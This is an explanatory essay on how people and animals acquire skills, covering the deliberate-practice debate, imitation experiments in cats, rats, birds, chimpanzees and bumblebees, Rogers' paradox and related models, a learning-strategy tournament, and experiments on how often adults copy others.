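*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) cites newer evidence that people usually become competent earlier than older studies suggested, and says that the Tsimane of Bolivia have acquired most of their skills by the age of 20. In one of the older studies, *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of eastern Paraguay*, Walker, Hill and colleagues found that hunting success peaked well after strength did. Another, in Lew-Levy's review, put the peak in Tsimane kill rates at 39.

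Hunting is also hard to learn from results alone. A Tsimane hunt lasts almost nine hours on average, and about two thirds of hunters come back with meat, according to ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020). At that rate, a hunter would expect 20 successes in 30 hunts, but luck could easily add or remove two or three. Raising his chance of success to 75 per cent would add about as many, so he could improve his method and not notice for months. Advice from an experienced hunter may therefore save him a lot of trial and error.

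The evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that foragers need decades of practice comes from the Hadza. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe (2002) compared Hadza who had spent years at boarding school with others who had lived in the bush all their lives. The first group had missed a lot of practice but were no worse at digging up tubers or shooting arrows at a target. Men and women also dug equally well, although women spend far more time digging. The tests may have missed the skills that take longest to learn, since they didn't require people to find prey or hit a moving animal. But they show that years of extra practice don't always make people noticeably better.

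### Why some people become experts

The psychologist Anders Ericsson gave practice a much larger role. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists and pianists how much they had practised alone. The most accomplished had averaged about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than less accomplished players. Ericsson's team called this deliberate practice, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance, and argued that it largely explains why some people perform better than others.

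Brooke Macnamara and colleagues tested this claim in 2014 by combining 88 studies. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected results. Deliberate practice explained 24 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 23 per cent in music, 20 per cent in sport, 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent in professions. Overall, it explained 14 per cent. (Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, gives slightly different figures, from before the correction.)

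Ericsson rejected almost all of these studies because they did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Ericsson (2016) also complained that a later analysis of sport had left out two studies of individual training with a coach, which found correlations with performance of 0.87 and 0.92. But comparing groups of athletes chosen for their different levels can exaggerate such correlations. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier used many of the rejected studies as evidence for his theory.

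The two sides also disagree about how to correct for people's faulty memories of how much they practised. If $r$ is the correlation between practice and performance in the data, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the corrected correlation is

$$r_c = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Squaring the correlation between practice and performance gives the share of the differences in performance that practice explains. In 2019 Ericsson and Michael Harwell selected 14 of the 88 studies, with an average correlation of 0.54. They assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for the measures of practice and 0.8 for those of performance. Correcting for these raises the correlation to 0.78 and the share to 61 per cent. If both reliabilities are 0.8, as some of Ericsson's earlier work suggests, the share is 46 per cent. So even with the studies they selected, it is uncertain whether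 practice explains more than half of the differences.

#### What the remaining differences mean

These percentages measure how much of the difference in skill between people is explained by differences in practice, not how much of one person's skill comes from practice. Suppose ten people who have never touched a piano each practise for 1,000 hours. All of them improve a lot, but some end up better than others. Practice explains none of those differences, because they all did the same amount, yet none of them could have learned to play without it. So a figure of 14 per cent does not mean that the other 86 per cent of a person's skill comes from talent or from watching.

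Hambrick and colleagues agree that practice can transform what someone can do. In one of Ericsson's early studies, a student who practised remembering random digits for more than 200 hours went from recalling about 7 digits to 79. But people need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level. In Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli's study of 90 chess players, those who became masters had needed from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours.

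Some of this variation probably comes from errors in people's memories, and some players may have practised more effectively or had better teachers. People also differ in abilities that affect how quickly they learn. Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2014) found that identical twins who had practised music more than their co-twins were no better at telling melodies, rhythms and pitches apart. This suggests that genes and family background affect both how much people practise and how well they do on such tests, though telling notes apart is a different skill from playing an instrument.

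Deliberate practice, too, involves more than trial and error. In many of Ericsson's descriptions, a teacher chooses the exercises and helps the learner improve. A violin teacher may demonstrate a passage, listen to the pupil play it, and then demonstrate it again to show what went wrong. A study that counts hours of practice may include the work the teacher set without recording how much the teacher helped.

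Demonstrations can also help experts when someone finds a better method. At the 1968 Olympics, Dick Fosbury won the high jump by going over the bar backwards, and within about a decade most top jumpers were using his technique. They had practised the older techniques for years, and most might never have thought of his. After seeing it, they still had to practise jumping to learn how to time their own run-up and take-off.

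## How much other animals learn by copying

High jumpers could learn a new technique after seeing Dick Fosbury use it. Thorndike's puzzle-box experiments led him to believe that cats, dogs and chicks cannot learn a new act by watching. His experiments made trial and error the standard explanation of how animals learn.

Thorndike (1911) describes in *Animal Intelligence* boxes that a hungry animal could escape by a simple act, such as pulling a loop or stepping on a platform. To test imitation, he divided one box with a wire screen so that a cat on one side could watch another cat pull a string, walk out and eat some fish. He counted how often the watcher was looking, then put it alone in the compartment with the string. The watchers clawed and bit just as inexperienced cats did. Their times to pull the string were long and irregular, and all but one got slower or failed after more demonstrations.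 In another box, a cat that had seen a loop pulled with the teeth pulled it with its paw.

Dogs did no better. Two that had failed to get out of a pen watched a third dog escape by jumping up and biting a cord. Thorndike tested them alone after every 20 or 30 demonstrations, and although they jumped, pawed and bit, they never jumped at the cord. He gave each of his chicks about ten demonstrations, but only one then performed the act, and he put that down to accident.

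Thorndike concluded that psychologists should explain animal behaviour without imitation until they were sure they had found it. Under this rule, unclear evidence counts in favour of trial and error. He made an exception for monkeys and apes because everyone agreed that they imitate and he had no evidence of his own. The monkey he had bought to test was still too wild after two months. Most psychologists before Wolfgang Köhler went further, according to *The irreconcilability of insight*, and thought that trial and error accounted for all animal thought. Köhler challenged this view with chimpanzees that stacked boxes to reach bananas, but his challenge was about reasoning, not copying.

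Later work suggests that Thorndike was roughly right about untrained cats. *Cats Did Not Change Their Problem-Solving Behaviours after Human Demonstrations* (2023) reports three experiments, with the result stated in its title. But *Did we find a copycat?* describes a cat called Ebisu whose owner spent 21 sessions training her to match actions on command. When the owner then slid the lid off a container, an action Ebisu hadn't been trained to match, Ebisu slid it too on her first attempt. We can't conclude much about cats in general from one cat, but Thorndike's cats had no such training.

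His tests were also narrow. He asked whether an animal would reproduce a particular act soon after seeing it, but an animal can learn a lot from others without doing that.

### Learning where the food is

Bumblebees prefer flowers that already have other bumblebees on them. *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* explains this as ordinary association, which does not require imitation. A bee that often finds nectar where other bees are feeding comes to associate food with both the sight of a bee and the colour of the flower under it. Bumblebees can also learn from others to pull a string that drags an artificial flower within reach. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* explains this by similar associations and trial and error.

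Young birds also learn from others where to search. Truskanov and Lotem's *The importance of active search for effective social learning* found that fledgling sparrows were better at learning which colour marked hidden seeds when they had to dig where their "mother" pointed than when she showed them seeds in plain view. They seem to have needed to search for themselves, even with her guidance.

Black rats are the best example of how much an animal can depend on others without imitating them. In Israeli pine plantations, they live almost entirely on pine seeds. To get the seeds without wasting energy, a rat has to strip the scales from the base of the cone upwards, following the spiral. Joseph Terkel and colleagues gave cones to 222 hungry laboratory-reared rats for several weeks, and only 6 worked out the method. More than 90 per cent of pups raised by a mother who stripped cones learned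 the method, even when she was a foster mother and their birth mother could not do it.

The pups could also learn without a demonstrator, although this looks like imitation. When an experimenter started the cones properly with pliers, more than 70 per cent of young rats learned to finish them and became efficient strippers. A pup with a skilled mother takes her half-stripped cones, so it practises the easy part before it has to do the hard part. Nearly all of these rats therefore got the skill from another individual, perhaps without copying any movements.

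#### Squirrels

Squirrels can learn by watching other squirrels, though people often name them as animals that learn alone. Sutton, for example, told Patel that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school.

Peter Weigl and Elinor Hanson (1980) gave hard-to-open hickory nuts to American red squirrels that had never eaten them. Squirrels that had watched an experienced squirrel feed on the nuts learned to open them faster and with less effort than squirrels that had only practised. The watchers still had to gnaw through the shells themselves, so watching reduced their trial and error but did not replace it. The comparison does not show whether the watchers copied how the experienced squirrel held and bit the nut, or only learned that the nuts were worth opening.

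Grey squirrels can learn from others to do the opposite of what they saw, which is social learning but not copying. Lisa Hopewell and colleagues (2010) let each squirrel watch another take a nut from one of two pots. Some squirrels then found food only in the same pot, and others only in the other pot. Those that had to choose the other pot learned better. When a piece of card marked one of the pots instead, there was no clear difference, so the squirrels seem to have had expectations about other squirrels in particular. It makes sense for a squirrel to expect a pot to be empty if another squirrel has just visited it.

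Neither experiment contradicts Sutton's main point, since nobody tells a squirrel the right answer and it must find out for itself what works. But they make squirrels a poor example of an animal that learns nothing from others. The experiments could not measure how much wild squirrels learn from others.

### Copying a result

Great tits offer a better chance to measure how much wild animals learn from one another, because researchers can fit them with microchips and record every visit to a feeder. Lucy Aplin and colleagues (2015) put puzzle boxes in a wood near Oxford. A bird could reach a mealworm by sliding a door left or right, and both ways worked equally well. In each of several parts of the wood, the researchers released two birds they had trained to slide the door one way. On average, 75 per cent of the local birds learned to open the box, and most slid the door the same way as the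 trained birds. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning*, which describes later work on the same populations, reports that these preferences lasted for generations.

Some birds in areas with no trained bird also discovered how to slide the door open, so great tits can invent this skill themselves. The trained birds made it more common and determined which version spread.

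A later experiment traced how young tits learn the same kind of task. According to Scimex's *Young birds learn from older siblings, not their parents*, it involved 51 breeding pairs and their 229 offspring. Parents contributed little directly, although young birds were more likely to solve the puzzle if their parents were good at it. Those that were not the oldest of their cohort seem to have learned almost entirely (over 90 per cent) from their older siblings. UC Davis adds that the boxes recorded tens of thousands of solutions over ten weeks. The researchers had to infer from these records who had learned from whom.

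So nearly all the younger siblings learned this one task from other birds. The figure does not show what the siblings learned by watching, which may have been only the side where another bird was feeding.

### Copying a movement

Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall (1996) tested whether Japanese quail copy movements. The birds could press a pedal by pecking it or by stepping on it. The pedal moved the same way in both cases, so only the bird's movement differed. Quail were more likely to use the method they had watched another quail use.

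Heyes's theory would explain copying in birds without any special ability. Birds that feed in a flock often peck while they see other birds pecking, so they have plenty of chances to link the sight with the movement. Thorndike's cats had probably never watched another cat pull a string while pulling one themselves.

#### How fledgling sparrows come to match their mothers

A bird can pass a two-action test without imitating accurately. Truskanov and Lotem (2017), in *Trial-and-error copying of demonstrated actions reveals how fledglings learn to ‘imitate’*, showed this by recording everything that young house sparrows did, and not only whether they used the action they had seen:

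1. The researchers reared the sparrows by hand and got them to follow a model of an adult sparrow as they would follow their mother.
2. The model "mother" found seeds in a small well covered by a leaf. Some fledglings saw her push the leaf, and others saw her peck it.
3. When the fledglings tried the task, they did not simply reproduce her action. They also used actions she had never shown them, though these were related to hers.
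4. Over time, they adjusted their own actions by trial and error until they found seeds with the action she had demonstrated.

The demonstrations influenced what the fledglings tried, and the fledglings learned much of the rest through practice. They learned whichever method they had seen their mothers use, pushing or pecking, so the final result alone would look like imitation. Every fledgling had a mother to follow, so the experiment does not show how many would have found the seeds without one.

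This is a problem for any two-action test that counts responses over many rewarded trials, because the animals have time to learn during the test. A match on the first attempt is harder to explain that way, and Heyes and Saggerson reported one in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*. Their budgerigars watched another bird remove a stopper from the lid of a box by pulling it up or pushing it down. The observers could then get the food inside by removing the stopper in either direction, but from their first removal they favoured the direction they had seen. However, they may have copied the stopper's movement rather than the bird's.

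Birds can copy movements, at least those they already make. *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans* describes an experiment in which birds watched a trained bird perform actions in response to a person's hand signals. Half of the watchers learned to flap their wings on the signal, an action that moves no object, while none of the birds without a demonstrator did. The researchers rewarded correct responses, so trial and error probably helped. But some birds copied an action such as spinning round straight after seeing it, before anyone had rewarded them for it.

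### Whether apes copy know-how

Researchers agree that wild apes learn from one another in some way. Different groups of chimpanzees use different tools and techniques, often with no obvious environmental cause. The dispute is about whether apes can copy "know-how", meaning how to perform an action they would not have come up with by themselves.

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello argued in 2009 that there is no good evidence that chimpanzees can copy each other's techniques. They think each chimpanzee reinvents its group's skills. A young chimpanzee that sees others fishing for termites learns that termites are food, where to find them and perhaps that sticks are useful. It then works out how to fish for itself. They think groups differ because their members get different opportunities and encouragement to invent things. Tennie calls the skills that members of a species can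 invent alone their "zone of latent solutions".

The main evidence for this view is that apes reinvent behaviours without a model. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, cite reports of captive apes that cracked nuts, scooped algae or ate nettles in the special way that wild apes do, although they had never seen it done. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, chimpanzees with no demonstrator eventually discovered nearly all the methods for getting at some food, missing only unscrewing part of the tool and sucking. Apes are also bad at copying movements that achieve nothing familiar. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* suggests that apes may copy only results.

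Successful two-action tests do not establish that apes can copy know-how. Horner and Whiten found that chimpanzees that watch someone lift a door are more likely to lift it, but chimpanzees that have seen no demonstration also discover how to lift and slide doors. Tennie and others who share his view argue that the demonstration helped the chimpanzees choose between two methods they could have discovered themselves. To show that apes can copy know-how, researchers need to find a skill that apes fail to invent, and then show that an ape can learn it from another.

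#### Nuts that nobody cracked

Kathelijne Koops and colleagues (2022) tested whether wild chimpanzees would learn to crack nuts without others to copy. They worked in Guinea with chimpanzees that do not crack nuts, although some neighbouring groups do. For more than a year they left stones and nuts at two sites, and also supplied nuts already cracked. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, roughly 20 chimpanzees made about 100 visits, and none learned to crack a nut. Koops and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees need to copy the skill from others.

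Critics answered that these chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, and so had no reason to invent a way to open them. Many did not seem interested even in the nuts that were already open. The experiment also included no one who could crack nuts, so it could not show that the chimpanzees would have learned from a demonstrator.

There is also a problem of numbers. About 2.7 per cent of Terkel's rats (6 of 222) discovered how to strip pine cones. If chimpanzees invented nut cracking at the same rate, a test of 20 motivated animals would find no inventor 58 per cent of the time:

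$$\left(1-\frac{6}{222}\right)^{20} \approx 0.58$$

Tennie asks whether any chimpanzee could invent nut cracking, which is a separate question from how most chimpanzees learn it. Even if he is right that some could invent it, most may still depend on others to learn it.

#### A vending machine for chimpanzees

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested both halves with 66 chimpanzees in two large woodland enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. One of the researchers, Call, had helped propose the reinvention view in 2009. The team built a box that gave out peanuts in return for a wooden ball. A chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole in the drawer and let the drawer close.

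For three months, each group had a working box with about 75 balls around it. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts, because in both groups they once broke the lid off, but none of the 66 worked the drawer. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and nobody found a ball inside one.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. After that, the groups had 39 two-hour sessions with the box over two months. Of the other 64 chimpanzees, 14 learned to work it. All 14 had been within a metre and a half of a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. Rachel learned after 9 such observations and May after 301, while Renate had 406 and never learned.

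To estimate the effect of watching, the researchers compared the order in which chimpanzees learned with how much each had seen. In their model, a chimpanzee that has watched $n$ successes learns at a rate

$$r = r_0(1 + sn)$$

where $r_0$ is its rate without any watching. They estimated that $s$ was at least 0.461, so ten observations would make a chimpanzee learn at least $1 + 10 \times 0.461 = 5.61$ times as fast. The data could not set an upper limit. They fit anything from 18.5 to 100 per cent of the learning being social, so the model is much better evidence that watching helped than of how much it helped.

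All 66 chimpanzees failed in the first phase, which makes a large effect more likely, but the demonstrators were not the only difference between the two phases. In the second phase, the researchers fixed the box to the mesh of the indoor building and a person supplied the peanuts, which may have made the task easier to notice or understand. These changes would not explain why chimpanzees that saw more successes tended to learn sooner.

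Watching seems to have helped in two ways. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes started handling the box sooner and, once they had started, solved it faster. Van Leeuwen and colleagues take the second effect as a sign that the chimpanzees learned know-how, but they accept that further experiments must rule out simpler kinds of social learning. For example, a chimpanzee might notice that balls go into the drawer and then work out the pulling and holding for itself. It would then have learned a skill it had failed to invent, without copying anyone's movements.

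That would already be more than many people expected of apes. It would not fully refute Tennie's side, which could say that the chimpanzee had learned what to use and where to put it. The two sides now disagree partly about whether the order of steps in a task counts as know-how, and if it does, the chimpanzees probably copied some.

#### Bumblebees that learned an unrewarded step

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), published on the same day in March, reported a similar result for an animal with a far smaller brain. The researchers built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red one and uncover some sugar solution. Two colonies had closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third had them for 24 days, but no bee opened one. A bee pushed a blue tab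 all the way only once, and it didn't go on to open the box.

Training a demonstrator took about two days. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put sugar under it, and tended to give up when the researchers removed the sugar. Yet 5 of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained bee learned to open the box without ever getting sugar for the first step. They had at most about 13 hours with the boxes, while the colonies without a demonstrator had 36 or 72 hours.

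The learners also picked up a particular technique. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed past both in one continuous movement. All five observers that learned had watched a squeezer, and none of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned. Squeezing may be easier to follow, since it keeps the bee moving along the path to the sugar. On average, bees that learned spent about twice as long close behind their demonstrators as bees that didn't, though with so few bees this could be chance. A bee that follows another along the box and arrives at sugar may learn the route by association, much as it learns which flowers to visit.

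Of the three learners whose results the researchers could compare, only two opened ten or more boxes afterwards. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that only humans can learn from others what they cannot discover alone, and it suggests that this ability does not require very sophisticated copying.

#### What orangutans eat

These experiments test one difficult skill at a time. An ape may also depend on others because it has many things to learn, even if each is easy. A wild orangutan eats a couple of hundred different foods, and a young one spends years with its mother before it has to find them alone.

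Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues (2025) used long-term records of wild orangutans in Sumatra to build a computer model of how their diets develop. Simulated young orangutans could discover foods by exploring, but they could also closely watch others eat, explore more after seeing others feed, and follow others to food. Their diets reliably became as broad as an adult's only when they had several of these kinds of social help. Without this help, they also failed to learn enough foods by the age when young orangutans leave their mothers.

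The result depends on how well the model estimates what an orangutan would discover alone, because nobody can raise wild orangutans in isolation to check. The result is also mostly about what to eat, and Tennie's side agrees that apes learn this from others. An orangutan could probably discover that any one of these fruits is good to eat, but it would not have time to discover them all.

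## When copying pays, and how much adults use it

A young orangutan that eats what its mother eats avoids years of testing fruit. But her diet may be out of date if the forest has changed since she learned it. Copying can therefore spread outdated information, and this risk grows as more individuals copy and fewer find things out for themselves.

### Rogers's model

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a thought experiment to show that natural selection can give humans the ability to learn from one another without making them better off on average, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn alone and always find the right behaviour, but they run risks in doing so, as a rat risks poisoning when it tries new foods. Others copy a random member of the previous generation,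 which in the simplest version carries no risk.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth $b$ and learning alone costs $c$. A snerdwump that learns alone gets $b - c$. A copier gets $bq$ on average, where $q$ is the chance that the copied behaviour is still right. (In Rogers's own version, an outdated behaviour helps half the time and harms half the time, so it is worth nothing on average.)

To find $q$, let $x$ be the share of the population that copies, and $u$ the chance that the environment changes in each generation. With chance $1-x$, a copier picks someone who learned alone and was therefore right. With chance $x$, it picks another copier, who was right with chance $q$. In both cases the behaviour is still right only if the environment has not changed since:

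$$q = (1-u)\big[(1-x) + xq\big]$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{(1-u)(1-x)}{1-(1-u)x}$$

Suppose the environment has a 10 per cent chance of changing each generation ($u = 0.1$), and learning alone uses up 30 per cent of the benefit ($c = 0.3b$). Learning alone then always yields a net benefit of $0.7b$.

| Share that copies | Copier's payoff | Average payoff in the population |
|---|---|---|
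| almost none | 0.90b | 0.70b |
| 25% | 0.87b | 0.74b |
| 50% | 0.82b | 0.76b |
| 74% | 0.70b | 0.70b |
| 90% | 0.47b | 0.50b |

The first copiers have more offspring than snerdwumps that learn alone, because nearly everyone they could copy has just checked the environment. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. The two ways of learning do equally well when $q = 0.7$, which happens when about 74 per cent of the population copies. If the share of copiers rises above that, learning alone does better and the share falls again.

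When 74 per cent of snerdwumps copy, the average payoff is $0.7b$, the same as if none copied. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox. The average payoff would be highest, at about $0.76b$, if roughly half copied. But a copier would then still do better than a snerdwump that learns alone, so copying would spread until the average payoff fell back to $0.7b$.

Rogers thought the model was far too simple to describe human culture realistically, but he drew some cautious predictions from it. The best foods to gather may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide, so foragers should work out for themselves what to gather. Hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to discover, so hunters should copy them.

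### Copying first and learning alone if that fails

Rogers thought that his model must lack whatever makes human culture useful, and he listed some of its simplifications. For example, its snerdwumps are no more likely to copy successful individuals than unsuccessful ones, and they cannot choose how to learn based on how good the available information is.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that average payoffs can rise if individuals switch between copying and learning alone. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied one way of switching, in which a learner copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

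In the example above, suppose that everyone does this and can tell for free whether a copied behaviour works. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour in every generation. A copy fails only when the environment has just changed, so a learner pays the cost of learning alone only one time in ten:

$$b - uc = b - 0.1 \times 0.3b = 0.97b$$

This is much better than $0.7b$, but it depends on checking being quick and easy. A cook can taste a neighbour's recipe in a minute, while a farmer who copies a neighbour's choice of crop may not know until harvest whether it was a mistake. In the example, someone who copied without checking in a population of checkers would be right nine times in ten and get $0.9b$. If checking took time and effort worth more than $0.07b$, copying without checking would do better, and some free-riding would return.

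In Enquist and colleagues' model, copying with checking always does better than pure copying. Other strategies can displace checking only if copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

A learner could also try alone first and copy only if that fails. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) compared this strategy with the reverse order in a simulated population of 6,400 individuals on a grid. Both strategies could raise average payoffs above those of a population that only learned alone. Under some conditions, though, individuals that copied at random and never checked outcompeted both. When individuals copied only their neighbours, pure copying could spread while leaving the population worse off than if nobody had copied, a worse outcome than Rogers found.

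### A tournament of learning strategies

These models compare only a few simple strategies. To test many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues held a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). Most of the 104 entries came from academics, although one by two school students came tenth.

Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents, which had 100 possible behaviours to discover. Most behaviours paid little and a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In every round, an agent made one of three moves:

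- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random, and find out exactly what it pays.
- **Observe:** learn a behaviour that another agent is performing, with some risk of error about the behaviour or its payoff.
- **Exploit:** perform a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

An agent earned nothing in a round it spent on Innovate or Observe, so copying took up as much earning time as learning alone. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those that earned more per round were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. An entry scored well if its agents came to make up a large share of the population.

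Copying did better than the organisers had expected. Entries that relied more on Observe when they learned tended to score higher, and the top two hardly used Innovate. Good entries also spent little time learning and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped, when their old behaviours were probably out of date.

#### How the winner worked

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap wrote the winning entry, discountmachine. It trusted information less as it got older. If an agent had learned $i$ rounds ago that a behaviour paid $w$, discountmachine estimated its current value as

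$$w_{exp} = w(1-p)^i + \bar{w}\big(1-(1-p)^i\big)$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and $\bar{w}$ is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose an agent saw a behaviour pay 20 ten rounds ago, the average is 5 and $p$ is 0.05. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the payoff has not changed, so the behaviour is now worth about 14. The agent should therefore prefer a behaviour that it has just seen paying 15.

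The runner-up used the same formula as discountmachine, but discountmachine also gave less weight to old information from other agents when payoffs changed quickly. It also estimated whether another round of learning would earn more in the long run than using a behavior already learned. As a result, its agents spread their learning more evenly over their lives than those of any other finalist.

#### Why copying did so well

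Copying did well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. An agent that observed others therefore saw behaviours they had chosen over their alternatives, without having to try the poor ones itself, while an agent that innovated got a behaviour at random, and most of those were poor. With the kind of payoffs used in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours yields 1.5 times the average payoff, and the best of five yields about 2.3 times the average.

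Rendell and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from other agents' choices, and copying then performed poorly. They also rewrote discountmachine to learn only by innovating, and it came last among the finalists. Against the original, this version established itself only when every payoff had about a 50 per cent chance of changing each round. Copying won even though 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent no new behaviour, nearly always because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

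Part of the difference from Rogers's result comes from how the tournament treats learning alone. Rogers's snerdwumps always find the right behaviour when they learn alone, while a tournament agent that innovates gets a random one. Real trial and error usually falls between these, since someone trying to open a box does not move at random but may not find the best method either.

The free-riding that Rogers described persisted in the tournament. Entries that beat the others tended to produce lower average earnings when everyone in the population used them. Entries that relied entirely on copying could keep earnings high only because occasional copying errors introduced new behaviours. Without these errors, discountmachine still beat the other finalists, because some of them innovated and it could copy what they found.

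*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, which had 51 entries and let agents improve the behaviours they knew. It reports that copying was also the most efficient way to learn in this tournament.

### How often adults copy in experiments

In experiments, many adults don't often copy a successful person when they get the chance, which is surprising if copying is usually such a good bet.

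Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, asked 292 students to design arrowheads on a computer. Each student chose a height, width, thickness, shape and colour, then went on a virtual hunt, which scored the design out of about 1,000. Higher scores earned the students more money. There were three seasons of 30 hunts, and the best design changed each season. On every hunt after the first, students could either adjust their own arrowhead or copy one of five earlier participants who had learned alone, and they could see how well each was doing.

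The regression results imply that, in the first season, British men copied on about 14 per cent of hunts (4 out of 29), and men at a university in a fairly traditional part of mainland China copied on about 26 per cent (7 or 8 hunts). Women copied somewhat more in both groups, at about 19 per cent for the British and 33 per cent for the mainland Chinese. Hong Kong students, and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, copied about as little as the British.

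In the second season, students who copied more scored higher in all four groups, so most of them would probably have gained by copying more. In the first season, this was true only of the British and mainland Chinese students, because the best people the other two groups could copy were no better than an average student who learned alone. But the experimenters did not decide who copied, so part of the link could exist because better players were also quicker to see that copying was worthwhile.

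During the third season, the best design changed three times without warning. The British, Hong Kong and immigrant students copied more than before, and the mainland students copied about as much. The researchers had expected less copying, since a copied design might be out of date. People may copy more when they are unsure what to do, even if the same change could have misled the person they copy.

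Mesoudi and colleagues cite eight earlier studies in which people copied less than would have earned them the most. These studies include one from 2005 by Richard McElreath and colleagues in the United States, and others in Britain, Germany and Sweden. An online quiz in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* produced a similar pattern. Of the 225 participants, 155 copied on fewer than 10 of the 100 questions, including 68 who never copied. Only 19 copied on more than half, though one copied on 96. People who copied more scored higher, at least when they could see how successful or how popular the others were.

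#### How much weight people give to other people's estimates

Other experiments measure how far people move towards someone else's opinion. A participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a revised one. The weight on the other person's estimate is

$$s = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{other's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 40, sees another person's estimate of 60 and moves to 47 has given that person's estimate a weight of 0.35. The average weight was 0.37 in *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* and 0.39 in an experiment in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*. People give their own opinion more weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Olivier Morin and colleagues, who reviewed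 the evidence in 2021, describe it as a waste of social information.

How much people lose by this depends on how many others they hear from. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average squared error of the revised estimate, compared with that of one person's estimate, is

$$(1-s)^2 + s^2$$

At the ideal weight of 0.5 this is 0.50, and at 0.37 it is 0.53. So people who seem to undervalue the other person's estimate still get more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. They lose more of the benefit when several people advise them. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, participants saw three other people's estimates and moved between 28 and 42 per cent of the way towards the average. If all four people were equally accurate and made independent errors, participants should have moved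 75 per cent of the way.

Children seem to discount others' estimates less than adults do. According to *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave other people's estimates about the same weight as their own, while twenty-year-olds gave them a weight of only about 0.2. In this experiment, these estimates always pointed towards the right answer, so the older participants' confidence made them less accurate.

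### Differences between people and between societies

People differ widely in how much weight they give to someone else's estimate. In the experiment with an average weight of 0.37, about half of the variation came from differences between participants. Some of the rest came from participants responding sensibly to the situation, as they gave the other estimate more weight when they were less certain themselves and when the other person seemed more confident. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* found that other people's confidence mattered most to participants who lacked confidence, which can mislead them when the confident person is wrong.

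The reason societies differ is less clear. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that contact with Western culture had made the Hong Kong and immigrant students rely more on themselves. But the immigrants came mostly from China's three largest cities and had chosen to study abroad, so they may have copied little before they left. The students' answers to a questionnaire about individualism did not predict how much they copied. Researchers have also found low copying in Bolivia, so it is not confined to rich Western countries.

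People may partly learn from experience how much to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that learning from reward can explain several habits of copying, such as following the majority or copying successful people. If so, people whose copying was rewarded in the past will copy more. A student whose school rewarded original answers might then copy less than one whose school rewarded repeating the teacher's method, and both might keep their habits in an arrowhead game even if those habits don't suit the game.

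### Whether people really copy too little

In many of these experiments, people seem to copy less than they should to get the highest score. It is less clear that they copy too little in everyday life. Laboratory tasks are usually short and safe, and participants can make reasonable progress alone. Someone who designs a bad arrowhead in an experiment loses a few points, but mistakes outside the laboratory, such as eating the wrong mushroom, can kill. Some participants probably also enjoy solving the puzzle, or think the experimenter wants them to solve it themselves.

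The rules of a task can also discourage copying. Mesoudi's students had to copy another person's whole arrowhead and could not adjust it until the next hunt. In the online programming contests described in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, entrants could copy code and change it before submitting it. Only 3.8 per cent of entries had new code in at least half their lines, and half of all entries were very similar to the current leader's. These figures count entries, not people, so a few busy contestants could account for many of them. Even so, they show that adults can copy a great deal when they can see which solution is best and build on it.

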